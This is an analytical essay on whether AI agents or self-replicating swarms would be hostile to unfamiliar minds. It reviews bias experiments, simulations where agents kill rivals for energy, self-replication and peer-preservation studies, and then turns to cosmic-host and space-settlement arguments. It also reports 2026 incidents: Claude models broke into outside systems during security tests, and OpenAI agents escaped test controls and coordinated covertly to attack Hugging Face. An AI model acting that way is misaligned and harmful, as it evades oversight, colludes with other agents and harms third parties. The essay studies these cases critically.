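Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour things that a language model has described. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then compared the human and AI descriptions and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first, and did not tell the models who had written each description.

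Thirteen people made the same kind of choice for descriptions by two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Description | Models preferred the machine's version | People preferred the machine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

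If the machine-written descriptions were simply better, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. The gap for products is too large to dismiss easily, but only six people judged each kind of description, and all five models are long out of date.

Models may prefer machine-written text without favouring their own kind. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing over that of the other four. After adjusting for each writer's general appeal, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points. The result may differ in other settings. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) report that models do favour their own text when they screen job applications.

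One possible explanation is familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Argentine ants similarly accept unrelated ants that have the right scent. A mind with this preference could put unfamiliar minds at a disadvantage without being hostile to them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that if AI agents came to do much of the buying and selling, such a preference might gradually push people out of the economy.

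### Insiders and outsiders

In other experiments, researchers tell models explicitly who belongs to which group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text produced sentences that praised their own group and disparaged others. Only some of the models with further training did so, which suggests that the bias comes from human writing and that later training can weaken it.

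In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 copies of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, play schoolchildren split into two arbitrary groups. Each copy divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 was roughly even, and lower numbers were better for the first child. In one version, the average choice was about 6.9 when both children belonged to the same group, but 4.2 when the first was from the chooser's own group and the second was not. The bias disappeared when the researchers said that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of fairness towards people that applies only when it believes it is dealing with them.

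The choosers had nothing to lose, however. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models in about 4,400 small societies, typically with eight agents in two groups with meaningless names. When an agent had to give away all of its ten points, a group name alone produced strong favouritism. GPT-4.1 mini gave its own side 6.2 more points than the other, but the difference fell to 1.8 when it could keep points for itself. The difference shrank in all twelve models that had a large bias to begin with.

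The behaviour the agents had seen from others mattered more. After ten rounds in which each group had favoured itself, most of the OpenAI models favoured their own side by a further 3.5 to 8 points, even between strangers. When Chen gave the agents artificial histories, favouritism nearly vanished if the histories showed their group treating everyone equally, and it reversed if they showed their group favouring the other side. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to their group's behaviour. If a swarm's members worked like this, its first encounters could matter a great deal, because either tolerance or hostility could become the custom and sustain itself.

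Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points almost evenly whatever their group name or ordinary history. But a history of strong favouritism written by Chen made GPT-6 Astra take sides.

Groups also affect whom models believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, after seven other participants had all given the same wrong one. The models adopted the wrong answer at these rates:

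| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| Models of another family | 6.9% |
| The model's own arbitrary group | 16.4% |
| The other arbitrary group | 4.2% |

The models discounted a meaningless rival group the most, and their response to humans was not reliably different from their response to participants with no label. If distrust grew with unlikeness, the models should have trusted humans least. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may explain the response to humans, or that the models assumed unlabelled participants were human. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the group differences disappeared.

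Some results suggest the opposite. In *PowerBench* (2026), models refused requests from an AI agent more often than the same requests from a person, especially if the request would shift power from one party to another. Bo and Mok (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked models directly whom they trusted and had them bet on a human expert or an algorithm after seeing the record of each. The models bet on the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had done worse, but their direct answers did not match their bets. A general preference for machines over people does not explain all these results.

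### Sharing, attacking and reproducing

A swarm also needs to compete for resources and multiply. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of creatures foraging on a grid. Agents use energy whether they move or stay still, and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions listed these actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

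In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other agent immediately would roughly double that time. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

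These percentages are less precise than they look, because the published averages fit only six trials per model. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five trials out of six. Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among those that never attacked. The results also don't support the idea that AI systems are intolerant of unfamiliar minds, because both agents in a trial apparently ran on the same model, so GPT-4o was killing a copy of itself for its energy.

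A separate experiment tested reproduction using only GPT-4o-mini, with sharing and attacking switched off. With plenty of energy available, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps, and most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units. The researchers call this a sign of an intrinsic drive, but reproduction was one of the few actions the instructions offered, and a model may use an option just because it is available.

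The agents' behaviour after growth stopped may be more relevant to expansion. In a world with two rich patches of energy and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly settled down once they had plenty, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The two groups therefore behaved differently in the same environment, much as agents whose utility levels off may stop expanding while others continue.

Agents can also harm one another by taking too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes GovSim, an earlier test in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. It also cites evidence that better reasoning does not reliably make models cooperate. By contrast, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate in multi-round games where both sides could gain. Its results depended on the model and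 the instructions, and the evidence does not yet show that language models in general are either greedy or cooperative.

### Copying themselves to other computers

Reproducing in a simulation requires only choosing an action from a list. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to spread copies of itself across real computers without permission. The leading models of the time could do many of the individual tasks, but the institute did not think they posed a credible threat of replicating on their own.

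RepliBench and similar tests measure ability, not inclination, since the testers tell the model what to do. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides some evidence about inclination. It reports that eight models acted to protect another model without being asked. But protecting an existing model is different from wanting as many copies as possible.

Even a model that copied itself freely would be far from a self-replicating probe, because it would still depend on computers and power stations that people had built.

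### Role-play and settled dispositions

Researchers have also asked language models to play alien civilisations. In each round of CosmoAgent, an early attempt described in *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024), a civilisation chose a political system, managed its resources and decided how to treat any others it had discovered. It could offer friendship, cooperate or start a conflict.

Simulations in which AI models play civilisations can help explore what follows from a given set of rules. They are weak evidence about real aliens, because the models learned about aliens from human writing, including novels about hostile invaders, histories of colonial conquest and arguments about the dark forest. A model playing a frightened civilisation can produce a convincing reason to strike first because people have written many. Repeating the simulation would provide a better sample of those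 ideas but no new information about life elsewhere. If one model plays every civilisation, their decisions will also be similar in ways that the decisions of separately evolved minds might not be.

This problem affects other tests too. A role-played disposition comes from the instructions, so it should change when the role does, whereas a settled disposition persists across roles and wordings, and when the system has good evidence that its actions have real effects. The two differ in degree, and researchers can look for the difference by changing details of the situation that should not matter to an agent with a firm goal.

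Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o then attacked in one of six trials, down from five of six. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But GPT-4o may have attacked because the original instructions resembled a survival story, in which readers expect desperate characters to kill. With so few trials, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the added sentence had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

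Chen's results were more robust. Rewriting the instructions in plainer prose removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini, but in nine stronger models the effect persisted under all four wordings. This is reasonable evidence of a settled tendency to follow the group, at least in this kind of game. The same models favoured outsiders when their own group did, so the results are not evidence of a settled dislike of outsiders.

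### Harm without hostility

In two sets of incidents in 2026, AI systems harmed real outsiders rather than players in a game. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking security tests that required them to find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected.

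In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to other copies of the model without the earlier context, they were much more likely to identify the situation as real. Anthropic also reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise.

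Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned one, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination with other agents. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate. If Anthropic's account is right, the outsiders were harmed because they were in the way of the task, much as a planet's inhabitants would be in a case of indifferent harm. The models would presumably have treated another AI's system the same way.

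In the other incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on a set of security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack over six days. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

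Soffer and colleagues mention that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents for the group and passed their work on to two later generations. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* adds that they put the group's objectives above ethical concerns.

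This incident is the closest any AI system is publicly known to have come to behaving like a hegemonising swarm. Large numbers of similar agents formed a common identity without being told to, and outsiders suffered as a result. But the agents were trying to get past a test, and the published accounts do not describe them attacking anyone for being different. They also did not try to turn the world's computers into more agents like themselves. The incident is better evidence that machine agents can unite around a shared task than that they would be intolerant of other minds.

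Knowing whether a system was playing a role or acting on settled dispositions helps predict what it would do elsewhere, but role-play does not lessen the harm. Claude Mythos 5 harmed the people whose systems it entered just as much whether or not it sincerely believed they were part of a simulation.

### Longer times and stranger minds

None of these tests can establish what goals an AI system would have if nobody gave it a task. In almost every case, the instructions supplied a goal or a short list of actions, and the model's makers could change its behaviour by retraining it. A swarm, by contrast, would have to keep its goals with nobody left to retrain it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

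The tests are also extremely short. The Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. Barlow's probes would take about 10 million years to cross the galaxy, about 2.6 billion times as long as the longest run. The OpenAI agents passed a project through three generations, while Barlow's scheme needs about a thousand. Over that time, a tendency too weak to notice in a day's work could become decisive, or a strong one could fade.

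These experiments have not tested how models treat a truly unfamiliar mind. The outsiders were people, other language models or copies of the same model with a different label. All of them used human language, and the language models had learned from much of the same text. A better test would need a mind with neither human ancestry nor human training data. Self-copying programs that evolve in shared memory meet both conditions, but they are too simple to count as minds.

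## Machine intelligence from Earth

If a hegemonising swarm ever sets out from Earth, it will probably consist of machines far more capable than those in the experiments. It would meet humans first, but any aliens in its path would face the same danger, whether people had launched it deliberately or lost control of it.

### AI and the empty sky

AI takeover cannot by itself explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations, because an AI able to defeat its makers could expand in their place. It would have much the same reasons to expand as they would, since more resources help with almost any goal (instrumental convergence), and it could survive long journeys more easily.

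In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI usually ends a civilisation before it has a stable presence on more than one planet, so technical civilisations tend to last less than 200 years. Such short lifetimes would explain why radio searches have found nothing, because if a new civilisation arises in the galaxy once a century and lasts 200 years, only about two exist at any time.

The absence of probes is harder to explain this way. At one civilisation per century, the galaxy would have produced 50 million in the past five billion years. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leaving behind an AI that expanded, about 50 expansions would have begun. Garrett's proposal therefore works best if the disaster also destroys the machines, for example in a war that wrecks the power stations and chip factories they need, and this would have to happen almost every time.

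The silence of the sky also offers little reassurance about AI on Earth. If civilisations are rare, the sky would be empty even if every one of them ended by releasing a swarm.

### A universe of little value

In 2022, Nate Soares, who helped to prove the theorems about instrumental goals, wrote that he expected superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. He also expected it to fill the universe with something pointless, such as tiny molecular shapes, until it reached borders defended by distant alien superintelligences. Such an AI would be a hegemonising swarm that caused harm out of indifference.

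Like Hanson, Soares infers from humanity's apparently early arrival that expanding aliens exist. He guesses that we appeared between 100 million and ten billion years later than we could have, and that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away. The future of a region about 250 million light years in radius might then depend on what humans build. At the density Kipping uses, that region contains about 19,000 galaxies. The doubts about hard steps in evolution weaken both his estimate and Hanson's.

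Soares thinks the best future would come from humans working with a superintelligence that shared their aims. He expects humans without one to do much worse, a random alien species worse still, and a misaligned AI worst of all. He expects aliens to do better than the AI because they, like humans, would have evolved and may have come to care about their young or companions. An AI trained only to be capable would not have that history. He also thinks most misaligned AIs would have no conscious experience. He calls his probabilities rough, and no quantitative model supports them.

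He prefers human values but would welcome meeting aliens, even though humans would end up with less of the universe. He imagines ant-like people who would gladly kill humans and lay eggs in the corpses, but who trade instead because humans are too well defended. He argues that humans could still enjoy their company, since kindness to strangers is a human value that need not depend on kindness in return.

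He expects little war between such civilisations because both would have reached the limits of technology. But he tentatively guesses that many aliens would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker. This peace depends on equal strength, so it would not protect a young civilisation that meets a mature one.

### Successors and converters

John David Pressman, who writes about AI, objects that people use "doom" for outcomes of very different value. He distinguishes a successor species, which might kill us but go on to live in ways we could value, from a machine that converts everything into something worthless.

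He illustrates the difference with a choice between two buttons. One pauses AI for 30 years, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilisation. The other builds AI, with a 10 per cent chance that a successor kills everyone and then creates a future 70 per cent as good as ours would have been. On average, the pause loses 15 per cent of the future's value, and building AI loses 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 per cent. The comparison assumes that building AI quickly carries no risk of nuclear war.

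Pressman says he would choose the pause if the successor were a worthless converter. His figures do not support this, because they put the chance of losing everything at 15 per cent with a pause and 10 per cent without one. But the figures leave out harm to others, which is a reason to agree with him, since a converter would destroy any young civilisations it reached, whereas a ruined humanity would harm nobody beyond Earth.

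To judge how likely a valuable successor is, Pressman estimates the chance that AI would have each of several properties:

| Property | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | 80% |
| Existence as many minds and not just one | 90% |
| Care for one another | 99% |
| Boredom with repetition | 90% |
| Pursuit of real goals instead of tampering with its own rewards | 80% |
| Continued learning | 90% |

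Multiplying these gives 46 per cent, which he lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. The chance that all six are missing is 1 in 2.5 million, which he treats as the chance of a future with nothing of value.

Both products are valid only if the properties are independent, which is doubtful, since one training method could remove several at once. The low figure also depends on a future keeping some value if at least one property remains. If losing any one of them would ruin the future, as Yudkowsky has argued about human values, the same estimates give a 54 per cent chance of ruin. One critic added that a paperclip maker could still make paperclips even if it were conscious, cooperative and eager to learn.

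None of the six properties concerns outsiders. Machines could care deeply about one another, enjoy their lives and still dismantle every inhabited planet they found. Such machines would be a hegemonising swarm, yet they would still meet Pressman's standard for a successor worth having.

Pressman also doubts that AI will be as strange as Soares expects. Different models trained on data about the same world learn to represent it similarly, and researchers can translate between some models' internal representations without matched examples. This is evidence that machines will understand the world in similar ways, but Pressman accepts that they could still want different things.

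Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, further weakens the case for similarity. A critic cited an OpenAI employee's remark that repeating this training on the same data produces a slightly different personality each time. Pressman replied that reinforcement learning is a different process, because the model learns from its own randomly varied attempts and tends to reinforce whatever it already does. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that learning from existing data is safer than reinforcement learning, and that future AIs will differ from today's language models. If later systems learn mostly by trial and error, the friendliness of current models will be weak evidence that later ones will be friendly.

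Alien machines would have learned about the same physics, but not from human writing, so the argument for similarity is weaker for them. Even similarity does not guarantee peace, as the wars between Argentine ant supercolonies show.

### The wish to steer the future

Soares and the AI he fears would both decide what happens to thousands of galaxies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this resemblance in his 2024 series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". One of Carlsmith's examples is the essayist Scott Alexander, who feared that unrestrained competition would gradually destroy everything humans value. Alexander proposed installing "a Gardener over the entire universe" to protect those values.

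Carlsmith describes a simplified picture of agents that he finds in Yudkowsky's work. Each agent has values and some power, and every sufficiently intelligent agent seeks more power because power serves its values. In this picture, people who call an AI greedy for wanting the whole universe are greedy in the same way, and the only thing wrong with the AI is that it has different values.

Carlsmith shares much of Yudkowsky's concern about AI and does not conclude that the two sides are equally bad. Decent people limit what they will do for power. An agent whose gains from power level off, or whose goals end at a certain date, has less reason to seek it. Someone who would accept power if they could get it without doing anything unethical is very different from someone trying to become a dictator. But he thinks people who want to steer the whole future should worry about their own desire for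 control, because people who were sure they were doing good have caused so many disasters.

Human-led expansion would most resemble a swarm in how humans treated things they considered worthless. Soares imagines finding a region overrun by something that looks a little like life but clearly has no feelings. He would keep some of it in museums and clean up the rest. This is reasonable if the thing really is worthless. But Soares also thinks that many intelligent aliens may lack consciousness, that empathy is a poor way to detect it, and that consciousness may not be what makes a being matter morally. A mistake on any of these points could lead humans to exterminate beings that do matter.

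Soares is also unsure whether humans should guide the development of weaker aliens. The Culture's Contact section does this in Banks's novels, so critics who accuse the Culture of absorbing everyone could accuse a benevolent human empire of the same thing.

Wanting to shape the future is therefore similar in structure to what people fear from AI, but it need not lead to similar treatment of strangers. Much depends on whether anyone could stop the gardener after a mistake. Carlsmith mentions traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances, which exist partly because well-meaning rulers make mistakes. A gardener with no rivals would have to build such checks into itself.

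### Respect or exploitation

In an online discussion of colonialism in space, one participant conjectured that every collection of minds eventually settles into either respecting weaker minds or exploiting them, and that any balance between the two would be unstable. Good explorers would leave a small outpost in each system and protect whatever lived there, while evil ones would take most of the resources.

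Other participants soon suggested policies in between:

| Policy | Lifeless systems | Systems with only simple life | Systems with complex life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Convert | Convert | Convert |
| Conservation | Convert | Convert | Leave alone |
| Armed protection | Convert | Convert, except planets under protection | Use everything except the inhabited planet |
| Outposts only | Leave almost untouched | Leave almost untouched | Leave almost untouched |

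Competition could eliminate the middle policies, as the conjecture requires, if respecting life meant giving up many resources. If a third of all systems were inhabited, an exploiter would have 50 per cent more to use than an expander that avoided them. But if inhabited systems were rare, sparing them would make little difference, as in the race for territory. Armed protection would sacrifice even fewer resources. The simulation by Choi and Bowles settled into two opposed states, but only under conditions that distant civilisations might never meet.

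Human behaviour also counts against the conjecture. The same societies have long protected some animals and eaten others, and the British Empire traded with some peoples while dispossessing others. Such mixed treatment can last for centuries because people apply different rules to different groups.

The middle policies can still be disastrous for those they exclude. Earth had only microbes and other simple organisms for more than four-fifths of the history of life. A conservation policy that protected only complex life would have allowed an expander to convert the planet at any time in those three billion years. An expander that ran short of resources would also have a motive to count fewer creatures as complex.

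The participant who proposed the conjecture suggested using it to judge AI. A machine that would exploit weak aliens might exploit humans too, because to it humans are also a weak and unfamiliar species. That is a fair warning, but it is less safe to infer that a machine that treats humans well would also treat aliens well. Developers can train an AI to protect humans in particular, and such an AI might have no concern for anyone else.

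### Bostrom's cosmic host

If much more powerful minds already exist, an AI from Earth may have to consider what they want. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, develops this idea in roughly five steps:

1. There is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation in which we live.
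2. These beings may share norms, either because advanced minds develop similar values or because they find ways to cooperate.
3. Humans would have moral and practical reasons to respect those norms, much as a guest respects the rules of a house.
4. Any superintelligence we build should therefore be a good cosmic citizen, which is modest, cooperative and willing to defer.
5. The host may want us to build it, because a superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them better than we can.

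A swarm that tried to convert everything would be a very bad cosmic citizen. Bostrom thinks a host would care how cooperative a new AI was, and probably care less about exactly what it wanted. A cooperative AI is easier to build if its goals need only limited resources. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An agent whose utility grows in proportion to its resources is indifferent between the two, and would prefer a 2 per cent chance of a hundred galaxies to one for certain.

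Bostrom thinks it uncertain, and perhaps unlikely, that the observable universe contains other civilisations. His case for the host relies mainly on the possibility that the universe is infinite, that there are many universes, or that we are in a simulation. A host in an unreachable region could not punish a swarm. It could influence one only if the swarm cared about events in that region and believed that the host's behaviour depended on what the swarm chose. This resembles Oesterheld's case for cooperation without contact and has the same weaknesses.

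*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from early 2026, identifies five assumptions behind the argument. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate, and stable in their preferences on a very large scale. Some of those preferences must also give us moral or practical reasons to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent.

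The essay also distinguishes norms, which last because many parties expect one another to keep them, from domination, in which a rule lasts only because a much stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. Domination may give the weak a practical reason to obey, but it is a poor basis for a moral one. Distance makes norms harder to maintain, since neighbours may be able to check each other's conduct only near their shared border. Some advanced civilisations might also take no part in norms. For example, a civilisation that lay dormant until the universe was colder could wake to find that everyone else had agreed on rules without it.

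The most troubling possibility for the swarm hypothesis is that swarms belong to the host, or even run it. Bostrom allows that the host's members might mostly be misaligned AIs, and that nearly all such AIs might want the same thing. They might then prefer our AI to be misaligned too, because it would join them. He also imagines several ways of dividing influence over cosmic norms, including one vote for each unit of available energy. If expanders held 99 per cent of all resources, as in the earlier illustration, that rule would give them 99 per cent of the votes, and deferring to cosmic norms could mean deferring to them.

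Bostrom replies in part that newcomers should not simply impose the voting system they consider fairest. This is sensible advice for newcomers to an established society, but it is less convincing if that society took its territory from someone else. Showing that a civilisation has power does not show that it has moral authority. That requires a further argument, which Bostrom offers only as one of several possibilities.

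*What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a short list of norms that very different minds might accept: keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every being that matters morally, prevent extreme suffering, cooperate where decisions are linked, and avoid irreversible changes. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so the case for the first norm is strong. The case for giving weight to every being is much weaker, because an AI that only wants to make paperclips might cooperate with equals for its own advantage and see no reason to care about anyone who could neither help nor threaten it.

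### Limits on replicating probes

Humans can decide how their own machines should behave without knowing whether a host exists. They could allow probes to replicate for only a fixed number of generations, which would be less drastic than the ban on replicators that Sagan and Newman expected.

At the stellar density Hart assumed, about 12,500 stars lie within 100 light years of the Sun. If each probe made two copies, 14 generations would produce enough probes to send one to each star. The programme would make about 33,000 copies in total. Its makers would therefore expect fewer than one runaway if the generation counter failed less than once in 33,000 copies. Sending a probe to every star in the galaxy would take about 37 generations and 275 billion copies, and the counter would have to be more than eight million times as reliable to meet the same standard. A small survey is therefore much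 easier to keep safe than a galactic one, and its results could help people decide whether to allow more.

The inspections and shutdown orders that Ivliev expects makers to use would work badly over such distances, so a probe would need to carry its rules from the start. Barlow's probes would wait for instructions if they found complex life. Life on Earth was simple for a long time, which is a reason to make the probes wait if they find any life.

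### Terms for settling space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space. It also requires governments to authorise and continually supervise private missions, and to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. It has no specific rules for self-replicating machines, and no government could continually supervise a mission 50 light years away. An international agreement could fill this gap by requiring governments to approve the rules a self-replicating probe will follow, and to test whether it obeys them, before launch.

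One argument against any restraint is that aliens might settle the region if humans do not. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), last updated in 2019, examines this argument by counting only suffering. Suppose that settlement by a random alien civilisation would cause 1 unit of suffering, and settlement guided by human compassion half a unit. Let *P* be the chance that aliens would come if we stayed at home, and *Q* the chance that humans would lose control of their own expansion, which would then be as bad as the aliens'. Going causes *Q* + 0.5(1 − *Q*) units on average, and staying causes *P*. Going is therefore better only if

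*P* > 0.5 + 0.5*Q*.

With *Q* at 0.5, aliens would need to be more than 75 per cent likely to come, which the essay calls hard to defend. With *Q* at 0.9, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and someone who also counted happy lives could reach the opposite conclusion. But the formula shows that the case for getting there first is strong only if people can keep control of what they send.

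The essay gives a rough guess of about 70 per cent for the chance that settling space would increase suffering. It still advises people who want to reduce suffering to compromise with those who want to expand, dropping their opposition in return for safeguards such as promises not to spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations of minds in pain. Both sides could gain, but the deal has the same weakness as the Treaty of Waitangi. Settlers who accept terms while they need support at home may ignore them once nobody can enforce them, so the safeguards would have to be built into the ships and machines before they left.

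### Values for unfamiliar minds

Companies already write down some of the values they want AI to have. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticised an early version of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. That version considered mainly human welfare and near-term harms, and largely ignored animals, AI systems and other sentient life. According to *Constitutional AI Alignment*, Anthropic published a very different version of about 22,000 words in January 2026. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that this version could also be read as a policy for an AI that must consider other minds like itself.

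Giving an AI goals that need few resources, as Bostrom suggests, could also help, and he thinks this might be easier than making it share human values completely. Such an AI would still need some concern for whoever lived at the next star, though a little could be enough.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes giving cosmic norms a small weight in an AI's decisions and increasing it as evidence for them grows. Suppose an AI gives cosmic norms a weight of 1 per cent and human interests 99 per cent, and can measure both on the same scale. It would spare an inhabited world only if the loss, measured by cosmic norms, were more than 99 times the gain to humans. If the weight on cosmic norms rose to 10 per cent, the loss would have to be more than nine times the gain.

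Giving cosmic norms a large weight would be dangerous while they remain guesswork, because an AI could set human welfare aside for a host that does not exist. Developers might also struggle to give different systems the same weight. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) found that written instructions could steer Gemini towards cosmic norms, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted.

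Developers can teach an AI to be careful with strangers without first settling whether there is a host. They could require it to treat an unfamiliar system as a possible mind until it had good evidence otherwise, to prefer reversible actions, and to ask humans before destroying anything that might be alive. They could test these rules with simulated creatures that behave unlike humans or familiar animals, including some that offer nothing useful and pose no threat. If the AI spared those creatures even when it believed nobody was watching, that would be better evidence of tolerance than politeness to its makers.
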